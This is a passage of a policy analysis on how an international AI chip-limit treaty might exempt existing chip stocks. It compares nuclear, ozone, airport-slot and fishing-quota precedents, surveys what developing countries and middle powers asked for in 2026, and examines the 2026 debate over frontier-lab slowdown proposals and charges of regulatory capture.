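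India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and SIPRI estimates that it now has about 190 warheads. It lost access to much of the world's nuclear trade for decades because it stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in 2008, the main exporting countries agreed to let it buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the treaty.

A state that rejected a chip treaty would find it much harder to obtain the technology on its own than a state that rejected a nuclear treaty. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each kind of dual-use nuclear equipment under export control, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. Many states might therefore join a chip treaty, but some would do so only because they had nowhere else to buy. In a Pakistani magazine essay, *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, Ahmad (2026) argues that the United States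 only ever leased its nuclear expertise to other countries, and expects access to AI to be just as easy to revoke.

### A ten-year delay for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Industrialised countries first had to freeze their consumption at 1986 levels, then halve it by 1998, so countries that had used more in 1986 could legally go on using more than others.

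Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kg a head could delay these cuts by ten years to meet their basic domestic needs, according to UNEP's *Article 5*. During the delay, they could increase their consumption up to 0.3 kg a head. Their later cuts would be measured from their average consumption for 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kg a head, whichever was lower.

The 0.3 kg maximum limited how much countries could gain by raising their consumption in the baseline years.

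The treaty also let countries, under certain conditions, raise their 1986 baselines to include the output of factories they had already planned and then completed by the end of 1990. According to *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the extra production could not raise a country's consumption above 0.5 kg a head. A chip treaty could treat chips on order the same way, counting them only if they arrive by a set date and stay within an overall maximum.

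Even with its delay for developing countries, the 1987 version of the Montreal Protocol would have preserved a large gap in CFC consumption. The United States consumed roughly 1.3 kg per person in 1986, so halving that would have left it with about 0.65 kg. A developing country starting from the maximum of 0.3 kg would eventually have had to come down to 0.15 kg, less than a quarter of the US level. India and China stayed out of the 1987 agreement.

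China and India had a good deal of bargaining power over the Montreal Protocol because CFCs were fairly easy to make. Under the treaty's limit for developing countries of 0.3 kg a head, the two together could have consumed more than 500,000 tonnes a year, about half of what the whole world used in 1986. If they had stayed out, the treaty would not have limited them at all.

In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs and created a fund, paid for mainly by industrialised countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs. Its initial budget was $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A later amendment, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, confirmed that developing countries could also delay the stricter 1990 cuts by ten years.

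Every UN member state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and China became the largest producer after industrialised countries had to stop. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol is a much more encouraging precedent than the NPT, but it is hard to apply to chips. Industry could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and the companies that sold the replacements profited from the ban. AI developers have no comparable substitute for computing capacity. Every country's CFC allowance also eventually fell to zero, so the early users' advantage disappeared. A chip limit would probably let countries keep some chips indefinitely, so negotiators would have to decide how many each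 could have.

The fund's enlarged first budget of $240 million would buy fewer than 8,000 H100s at the mid-2025 price. Total contributions have since passed $4 billion, enough for about 130,000, which is less than a tenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A fund for chips would have to be far larger, or pay for something cheaper, such as rented computing time.

Latecomers would also have less to bargain with than India and China did, since few of them can make AI chips. China is the main exception, and might get concessions that the others could not.

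### Airport slots and the reserve for newcomers

An airport slot is permission to take off or land at a busy airport at a particular time. Under a 1993 European Union regulation, an airline that uses a series of slots at least 80% of the time in one season can keep the series for the same season the next year. Slots that airlines give up or don't use enough go into a pool, along with any newly created ones. Half of the pool goes to new entrants, unless they ask for less.

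The reserve's value depends on how many slots reach the pool. If airlines returned 1% of an airport's slots in a season and the airport created no new ones, the reserve would cover only 0.5% of the total. At the busiest airports, the pool contains few slots at attractive times because airlines almost never give those up.

The definition of a new entrant limits the reserve further. It usually covers an airline that would have fewer than five slots at the airport on the day in question. Since a return flight uses two slots, the airline loses its priority once it has two daily return flights. Two a day may be enough to start a service but not to compete with an airline that flies the same route every hour.

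When the European Commission proposed changing the definition in 2011, it said the existing rule spread slots among many airlines that were unable or unwilling to grow into serious competitors. This is a regulator's assessment, and it does not show how many of those airlines would have entered without the reserve. But it fits the rule's design, which helped newcomers start and then left them to compete with much larger airlines for the rest of the pool.

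Airlines that want to grow faster often buy slots from other airlines. EasyJet agreed in 2013 to pay Flybe £20 million for 25 daily pairs of slots at Gatwick, and Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one pair at Heathrow in 2016. Well-financed newcomers can therefore expand, but they may have to pay an incumbent for slots it originally received free.

The requirement to use slots can also be wasteful. Regulators relaxed the 80% rule during the pandemic, but Lufthansa said it would still have to operate about 18,000 unnecessary flights in the winter of 2021–22 to keep its slots. A similar test for chips would be even easier to satisfy, because an owner could run pointless calculations overnight at little cost in electricity. Inspectors would have to judge whether the work was useful, which is harder than checking whether a flight took place.

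In one respect, a reserve could work better for chips than for airport slots, because chips wear out and slots do not. In the example of the four invented parties, the world has 100 units of exempt chips. If owners retired 20% in the first year and the treaty put that capacity into a pool, reserving half the pool for newcomers would give them 10 units, five times what D started with. If owners could replace the chips they retired, the pool would be empty. If owners kept almost all their chips for nine years, as they might under a tight production cap, newcomers would have to wait nearly that long.

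### Fishing quotas based on past catch

Many governments have divided fish stocks by giving boat owners shares based on what they caught before the quotas began. Owners then have less reason to race each other for fish, and the government avoids taking away the livelihoods of people already fishing. Iceland introduced such quotas for cod and similar species in 1984, using catches from the previous three years. A 1990 law made the quotas transferable and indefinite.

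Fleets often shrink quickly once owners can combine their quotas. In Alaska's Bristol Bay red king crab fishery, 251 boats fished in the last season before quotas began in 2005, and 89 in the next. Many crew members lost their jobs. Part of this consolidation was intentional, since the fishery had far more boats than it needed. The number of boats is also an imperfect measure of how concentrated ownership became, because owners who stopped fishing could keep their quotas and lease them out.

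New fishers generally had to buy or lease quotas from existing holders, which is hard for young fishers without savings. Some governments have tried to limit this problem. Iceland, for example, caps the share of the total quota that one company may control, and since 2009 it has let small boats join a summer coastal fishery without owning a quota.

Consolidation would be more worrying for chips than for fishing, where a smaller fleet can catch the same amount of fish at lower cost. It would leave a smaller group of AI companies in control of a technology that affects the rest of the economy.

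### The Iceland decision

In 2001, two Icelandic fishermen, Haraldsson and Sveinsson, fished without quotas to create a test case. Icelandic courts fined them, and they complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

The committee ruled in their favour in October 2007. It accepted that Iceland could limit fishing to protect its stocks, and that favouring existing boats might have been reasonable as a temporary measure, but it objected to making the privilege permanent. Holders who no longer used their quotas could sell or lease them at market prices instead of returning them to the state for fair allocation to others. The majority found this discriminatory, though several members dissented.

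The committee asked Iceland to compensate the two men and review the system. Iceland replied in 2008 that paying them could lead to a flood of claims, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Follow-up Jurisprudence* (2008). It also said taking quotas back might be impossible without compensating their holders, even though under its own fisheries law quotas did not create a right of ownership. The fishermen disputed that holders would be entitled to compensation.

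Iceland's reply should worry anyone planning to end a chip exemption later. A clause saying that the exemption is not property would help, but Iceland had such a clause for its fishing quotas and still expected that it might have to pay compensation for cancelling them. Trading makes the problem worse because, after some years, many holders will have bought their quotas at full price, so cancelling them hurts people who never got anything free.

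After Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, a new government asked for more time. The committee closed the case in 2012 and, according to the Government of Iceland (2012), rated Iceland's response partly satisfactory. By then the government had introduced bills to open the fishery to more people. The Icelandic Human Rights Centre reports that quota owners called a protest outside parliament that June against a new fisheries law, which it says had split the nation. Four and a half years after the ruling, the quota system remained in place and Icelanders were still arguing about who should benefit from it.

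The decision has little direct legal force for a chip treaty. The committee hears complaints from individuals, so neither a state with a small quota nor an AI company could bring one, and the committee cannot force a government to comply with its decisions. Its reasoning is more useful, because it implies that a temporary exemption for existing chips would be easier to defend than a permanent replacement right, especially one that owners could sell.

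### What the cases have in common

| System | Did early holders' rights expire? | Did newcomers have a reserve? | Did early holders pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | None for weapons, but a promise of access to peaceful technology | No, though they promised to negotiate on disarmament |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, under the complete phase-out agreed in 1990 | A ten-year delay, with room to grow up to 0.3 kg a head | Yes, mainly through the fund |
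| EU airport slots | Only if the airline used them less than 80% of the time | Half of the pool | Not for the original slots |
| Icelandic fishing quotas | No | None at first; a small coastal fishery since 2009 | Not at first; an annual fishing fee since 2004 |

These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot establish a general rule. The Montreal Protocol did the most for latecomers and has universal membership, but the NPT has nearly universal membership and did much less for them, so wide membership is weak evidence that a treaty's terms are fair. States joined the two treaties for different reasons, and replacing CFCs was much easier than giving up a large stock of chips would be.

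These cases help show how the three provisions depend on one another. The airport reserve gave newcomers little because incumbents' rights rarely expired. Iceland's fishing fee made holders share some of their profits with the public but gave newcomers no quota. The Montreal fund made it cheaper for developing countries to comply, and worked alongside a phase-out that also applied to the countries that paid into the fund.

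When the parties agree on an exemption's expiry may matter as much as how long the exemption lasts. Once the ozone treaty had a phase-out schedule, early users' allowances ended unless the parties agreed to change it. Ending the nuclear privilege would require the consent of the states that have it, and Iceland faced possible compensation claims and protests from quota owners. If a chip treaty leaves the end of its exemption to a later conference, early holders will still be using their exempt chips and will have little reason to agree to end it.

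## What developing countries and middle powers have asked for

Latecomers have the most influence over an exemption before they sign the treaty, so it matters what they would ask for. Many governments said what they wanted on AI in 2026, at a summit in New Delhi in February, a UN meeting in Geneva in early July and a conference in Shanghai later that month. Developing countries made most of the requests. Middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea and the larger European states, have more money but also fear depending on the United States or China.

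Developing countries and middle powers have asked for chips of their own, affordable access to other people's chips or models, a say in the rules, and help with adopting AI. An exemption for incumbents would interfere most directly with a country's plans to own chips. It would affect access mainly through the price of rented capacity and have little effect on help with adoption, such as training for civil servants.

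### No stated position on chip limits

The main texts from these meetings (the New Delhi Declaration, the chair's statement from Shanghai and President Xi Jinping's speech there) do not mention a chip limit or an exemption for existing stocks, and none of the ministers quoted below from Geneva raised either subject. Governments seldom comment on a proposal that nobody has put to them, so their silence is weak evidence of what they would accept. Their reaction to an exemption can only be inferred from what they have said on other subjects.

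Bahrain came closest to addressing this question. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the Geneva meeting, its minister said it was leading early work towards a study of a global AI treaty that would deal with AI-related risks while respecting "national policy priorities". The minister did not mention hardware, and a state that insists on its own priorities might not welcome a limit on its chips.

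Two proposals from November 2026 could eventually lead to negotiations. Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants to pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, none of which deals with who may hold chips.

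### Affordable access

The New Delhi meeting was the first global AI summit held in the Global South, a loose term for developing countries (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agency for rural development as endorsing the final text. The endorsers recognise the importance of "enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" so that all countries can develop and use AI. They do not say whether "resources" includes chips. The only instrument they attach to this aim is a charter on spreading AI more widely, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding.

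India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that everyone had accepted the idea of democratising AI resources, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The endorsers include the United States, China and Russia, but they may have accepted only the phrase, since they would hardly have agreed so easily if the text had obliged them to share hardware.

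Ministers were more specific in Geneva. Indonesia asked for access to cloud and computing resources. Pakistan wanted shared computing projects and open-source models, and called inclusion without investment "an empty promise". Zimbabwe and Pakistan supported the Global Fund for AI that Guterres had proposed, which Zimbabwe's minister expected to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Senegal, speaking for a network of national training centres, added that Guterres's plan allowed donors to contribute in kind. Those contributions could be computing time, which a hyperscaler might find easier to give than money.

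A government that only wants to rent computing capacity could accept an exemption for incumbents if rents stayed low. But a tight chip limit would probably raise rents, as the shortage of 2026 did. States that ask for access therefore have a strong interest in how many chips a treaty permits, and in whether exempt owners must rent some of their capacity to outsiders at a regulated price. No minister in Geneva asked for such a rental requirement, though it would follow from what several of them did ask for.

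Foreign users can also lose access suddenly. Winter-Levy (2026) writes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that Anthropic offered its most advanced model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries earlier in the year. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended two models for everyone until the government lifted the order. A treaty could promise latecomers access to the incumbents' models in return for accepting an exemption, but after the events of June 2026, they would be right to ask what happens if the host government breaks that promise.

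### A voice in the rules

Developing countries ask for a say in governing AI almost as often as they ask for access. In Shanghai, Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Pakistan's minister wanted countries that have "just started climbing" to help write standards alongside those already at the top. Chad's minister complained that control of the technology's development is in very few hands. The Shanghai chair's statement calls for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power" and for equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026).

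African governments have also tried to agree on rules among themselves. Rwanda's minister told the Geneva meeting that 49 African countries, the African Union and the Smart Africa alliance had adopted an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali in 2025. The reason she gave was that companies find it hard to grow across borders when every market has its own rules. A common position could also give African states more weight in treaty talks than their chip holdings would.

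These demands conflict more plainly with the decision rules in the published treaty proposals than with their treatment of existing chips. The MIRI draft starts with an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China, and Plan A weights votes by bargaining power. A government that wants a say in decisions would have grounds to reject either proposal, even if it needed no chips. *From Divide to Delivery*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues more generally that developing countries need influence over governance even where they have access to computing.

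Some speakers also objected to early regulation. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said in Shanghai that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning", and that nations first had to be able to take part in the AI economy. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports similar warnings from other representatives of developing economies. Neither the minister nor Enkhbayar was discussing chip limits, and Enkhbayar no longer holds office. But if latecomers applied the same principle to chips, they would probably ask for time to build before any limit applied to them, like the ten-year delay developing countries got under the Montreal Protocol. Enkhbayar's view also poses a problem for Plan A, which would put nearly all American data centres in Mongolia.

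In Geneva, the US representative instead called voluntary cooperation between government and industry the only approach to AI security that is agile enough, and offered to spread American AI products across partner countries. That offer would help with access, on American terms, but would not give other countries a say in the rules.

### Help with adoption and China's offer

Many developing countries lack the engineers, data and reliable electricity to make good use of AI even if someone gives them computing time. The South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, argues in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) that access without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion". It asks for finance, energy and computing resources, as well as institutions that can test and verify AI systems. The Maldives, with about half a million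 people on scattered islands, told the Geneva meeting that the divide is in people and skills as well as tools.

The table shows what seven governments asked for in their Geneva statements. None asked other countries to give it chips or guarantee it a specific number of chips.

| Government | Computing or models | Rules | Help with adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Cloud and computing resources | Rules that allow for different levels of development | Training, local-language AI, voluntary financing |
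| Pakistan | Shared computing, open-source models | Joint authorship of standards | Support for data infrastructure and national strategies |
| Zimbabwe | Affordable computing power through a global fund | Mutual recognition of ethics standards | Skills and data through the same fund |
| Rwanda | More infrastructure | Harmonised rules within Africa | Skills and financing |
| Chad | Not raised | A part in building global governance | Support that reflects each country's means |
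| Maldives | Not raised | Systems that work together across borders | Long-term investment in skills, data and institutions |
| India | Not raised | A voice for every country | Closing gaps in capacity |

Each minister had only a few minutes to speak, so leaving out a topic is weak evidence that a government does not care about it. For example, India did not mention computing in Geneva, but five months earlier it had hosted the summit that put affordable access into a declaration.

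China has answered these requests mainly with training. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) promised developing countries a combined 5,000 training and seminar places over five years, or 1,000 a year. He also promised an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries and centres for AI applications with six regional groups, including the African Union and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Because the centres are a Chinese offer, they do not show what those groups would want from a treaty. Xi offered no chips, perhaps because China has few to spare. A year earlier, the Shanghai conference had described AI as an "international public good" in *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025).

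Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) the day before Xi spoke. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Brazil, Russia, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela among the signatories, with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Fudan University reports that Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed later. According to the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development. WAICO might therefore help members use AI and influence standards, but its published aims do not include pooling hardware.

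China has its own interests in this language. Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and the chair's statement asks for stable supply chains and fair competition for companies from all countries. Both fit China's complaints about American export controls. In treaty talks, China could argue that exempting existing chips would make the effect of those controls permanent. But it would be an uncertain ally for poorer states, because it already has far more chips than they do and would get a larger exemption.

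### States that want their own chips

Governments have sought chip ownership more through their budgets than through declarations. The European Commission's representative told the Geneva meeting that the EU was upgrading its public supercomputers and expanding its "AI factories and gigafactories", publicly supported computing centres for researchers and companies. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories. Brookings puts the public money at up to €10 billion, meant to attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

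Even if all €30 billion went on chips, it would buy about 1.1 million H100s at the mid-2025 price, slightly fewer than Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. Much of the money will go on buildings and power. The first gigafactories should open around mid-2028, so an exemption with an earlier cut-off date would not cover their chips.

Japan's plans are further along but smaller. Noetra, a project backed by 44 companies and organisations, is developing AI models for robots and factories, and plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If each were only as fast as a GB300, an older Nvidia chip, the cluster would equal just over 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The true figure should be higher because Rubin is faster. Brookings points out that the cluster would remain exposed to American jurisdiction, so owning the chips would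 give Japan only partial control over them.

### How much the Global South differs

India and the Gulf states would want different things from a chip limit than low-income countries would, though they are often grouped together. India's summit attracted investment pledges that Nolan puts at about $200 billion. Chatham House notes in *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) that US export caps would have constrained India, among other countries. The United Arab Emirates became the first international partner in Stargate, an American programme of very large AI data centres, which Chatham House treats as alignment with the United States from a position of strength. Chad's minister, by contrast, asked for help for countries with modest infrastructure.

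India and the Gulf states are also becoming suppliers. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) describes how they and China are expanding what they offer other developing countries, which gives those countries more choice of partners. A government that sells computing to its neighbours has a commercial reason to protect its own stock of chips, even if it calls for sharing.

These countries' interests would also diverge over how to allocate chips, though none has stated a position on it. A Gulf state with few people and many chips would benefit from an exemption for existing stocks, especially if the treaty counted chips by location. India would gain far more from quotas based on population. A poor country with almost no chips, such as Chad, would gain nothing from an exemption, but it might not use a large quota either. A single package for "the Global South" could easily satisfy India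 or the Gulf states without helping Chad.

### Strategies for middle powers

Analysts mostly agree that middle powers cannot match the United States or China. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the experience of India and the UAE that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not depend on either superpower. Chatham House says a country can specialise in something others need, align with a superpower, share resources with similar countries, or hedge between several partners.

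Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue that a middle power's best choice depends on how fast frontier AI advances and how far the best systems stay ahead of cheap alternatives. In the scenario they call "Chokepoint World", progress is fast, the gap is large, and Washington restricts the strongest systems. A middle power would then do best to hold a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut it off. They consider such leverage valuable in almost every future.

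A chip limit would change both of Carnegie's variables. It would slow the frontier, which should make the most dangerous scenario less likely. But if incumbents kept their private models and large stocks of exempt chips, the gap between the best systems and the rest could stay wide for years. Middle powers with leverage would then have good reason to use it during the negotiations, when the incumbents need their signatures.

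Brookings is warier of such pressure. American companies depend on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography machines, memory and materials, but Brookings thinks using this dependence as leverage would invite a confrontation the middle powers want to avoid. It prefers what it calls modular sovereignty, in which middle powers would pool whatever needs scale, such as computing centres and large training runs, while each kept control over how it used the results. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, ports and similar systems, where buyers may care more about who legally controls the technology than about its price.

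Public purchasing would supply much of the demand. EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, so even a small share spent on the coalition's products would far exceed the gigafactory subsidies. Members would get access to shared facilities in proportion to what they contributed, which could be money, energy, data or a market. The plan would still need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings acknowledges that existing European and national funds can provide only tens of billions.

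Two parts of this plan would affect the members' exemptions if a treaty later limited chips. Brookings suggests that members jointly buy and store advanced chips in case the United States cuts off their supply. If the treaty counted stored chips, those bought before its qualifying date would also enlarge the coalition's exemption. Members would be wise to agree whose baseline would include the chips in a shared computing centre before they built it.

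The United States might discourage countries from forming an independent European and Asian coalition. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. It warns that countries cannot belong both to Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing AI supply chains, and to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was probably WAICO, since Kazakhstan had joined both groups, but the wording could also cover the coalition. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If it did, a country that wanted American chips might have to stay out of the coalition and lose one of its few ways to bargain for better treaty terms.

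### What poorer countries can afford

Most developing countries don't control a supply-chain chokepoint or have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, published by the Center for Global Development, argues that high public debt leaves them little room for expensive AI industrial policies, whose full cost governments often measure badly. Adopting existing AI is more realistic, and governments can help by improving how they are run and making it easier for businesses to use AI productively. Fitzgerald (2026), in *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI*, reports that the World Bank has also urged low-income economies to adopt AI soon, while what it calls a golden opportunity lasts.

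Chip prices support Grigorian's argument. Buying all 50,000 chips allowed under the ceiling that the US Diffusion Rule set for most countries would have cost about $1.5 billion, before buildings, electricity or staff. Few low-income governments could justify that, and cheap power would not necessarily help them recover the money. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) uses a World Bank model to find that cheap power rarely makes a country a competitive exporter of computing. For these countries, a lack of money would limit chip holdings well before a treaty did.

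These countries still have a stake in an exemption. A country that cannot afford chips in 2026 may be able to in 2036, and a treaty that fixed holdings in the meantime would turn a temporary shortage of money into a lasting legal limit. If the treaty let countries lease out unused quota, even a government that never built a data centre could earn money from its quota. A country that follows Grigorian's advice will depend on computing owned by others, so it has good reason to care whether a chip limit makes that computing more expensive.

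Public statements are an imperfect guide to what these governments would accept. India objected that the NPT let the five recognised nuclear-weapon states go on enlarging their arsenals, but one of its ambassadors privately called that objection tactical. Demands for equality in AI may be tactical too, and a government that asks for an equal voice might accept cheap computing and a training programme instead. It is also possible that a government that asks only for access would refuse a treaty that formally ranked it below others.

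## The 2026 dispute over slowdowns and smaller companies

Developing countries feared being permanently second-rank, and a similar concern arose in the United States. From July to November 2026, people at the largest AI companies asked for slower development at the frontier, and critics accused them of trying to shut out smaller competitors. The main proposals would restrict what leading developers do with their chips rather than cap the number a company holds, and this would affect smaller companies very differently than a cap would.

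### What the companies asked for

The campaign began in July with an open letter asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed it, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, and the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. On 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

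Anthropic's chief executive set out a plan that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. The essay also promised time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That line supports the critics, since followers could not catch up during a slowdown that preserved the leaders' advantage. Amodei may have meant only that slowing down together would spare a company the losses of slowing down alone.

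In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation but rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. The outline includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous training runs (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). It also includes a "speed limit" that would stop a much stronger new model from helping to build the next one for 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). All these rules would apply to frontier models and the companies that build them.

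### The critics and their interests

NPR reported in September that a freeze could make large companies larger. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules meant to control it, often to keep competitors out. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same suspicion but offered no evidence. Sacks has an interest too, because venture capitalists make money from start-ups and the administration he advises had already rejected a slowdown.

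On 18 September, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece in a conservative outlet, likened such a waiver to permission to form a cartel.

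The subscribers would lose if the products they pay for improved more slowly, but a smaller developer might gain, because companies outside a cartel can usually take some of its members' business when those members limit output. The suit therefore gives more support to the claim that a slowdown would hurt customers than to the claim that a slowdown would entrench the leaders. It would support the second claim more strongly if the companies had also agreed to restrict outsiders. US antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation, even when that legislation would hurt their rivals, so seeking an Act of Congress would carry less legal risk than making a private agreement.

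Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. They are critics of corporate concentration, and the *Washington Monthly* published their article in its section on monopolies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly supported their case by saying that safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver. But companies can share a method for testing models without agreeing how fast to improve them. Structured talks could handle shared testing methods fairly easily, while an agreement on pace is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

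### Amodei's reply

Amodei argues that voluntary restraint cannot work on its own, because one company that defects can put the public at risk. Anthropic has still taken some steps alone. It waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on its successors, and it delayed its next training run from November to January to improve security and alignment.

These steps are some, though not strong, evidence against the simplest version of the capture charge, since a company that cared only about its lead would have little reason to slow itself down. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants to make law, and a leading company may lose few customers over a two-month delay. Amodei also says that Anthropic can influence other companies' safety practices more when it is ahead, which gives it a principled reason to want to lead as well as a commercial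 one.

AI safety advocates, as well as Sacks, criticized Anthropic's legislative efforts. When an Anthropic draft bill leaked in October, they complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their complaint is compatible with regulatory capture, because a company might well write a weak law for itself, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that the bill was mainly meant to burden start-ups with strict requirements. The November proposals were also poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

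### Where the law draws the line

Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies not working at the frontier. Whether a law would spare them depends on how it defines a frontier company. Sacks's most specific objection, made in October, was to the leaked draft's definition, which covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but expected the bill to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

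The arithmetic supports Sacks on this point. By the figures in MIRI's draft treaty, 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in just under four months. Renting them at the early September 2026 rate of $3.28 an hour per chip would cost about $9 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. If the number of operations were the only test, the law would cover many companies that are far from the frontier.

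A higher threshold might miss some of the leading companies' models. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from July, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. A company would still count as a frontier developer under the bill if it trained a single model above the threshold.

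Spending is a better test of a company's size. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the bill's "large" developers have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending. They must publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor certify that they follow it. Only the "very large" developers must also have a licensed organisation judge whether the framework is good enough. An earlier draft used only a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

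The venture capital firm a16z argues in *Who regulates AI?* that the cost of complying with state AI laws makes it harder for start-ups to keep pace with larger companies. A $1 billion threshold addresses most of that concern for new companies but not for serious challengers. At $3.28 an hour, $1 billion would rent about 35,000 H100s for a year, or 2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Certifying a safety plan would be a small burden for a company of that size, but a limit on its research would be a much larger one.

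### Whether followers would catch up

The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, has proposed limits on research. It has no chips to protect and wants slower progress because it fears an AI catastrophe. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies use at least 70% of their computing capacity to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else.

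Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) gives a milder example, in which a company cuts the share of its computing capacity used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. Capabilities research covers training stronger models and running experiments to improve methods and data. The company would log and classify every job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check.

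The four-party example, in which A holds 75 units, B 15 and D 2, can show how such a cap would affect followers. Suppose each party would spend 66% of its capacity on capabilities research without a rule. The table applies the catch-up formula to research capacity, assuming methods improve sixfold a year.

| Rule | A's research capacity | B's | D's | B's lag behind A | D's lag behind A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
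| No rule | 49.5 | 9.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 years | 2.0 years |
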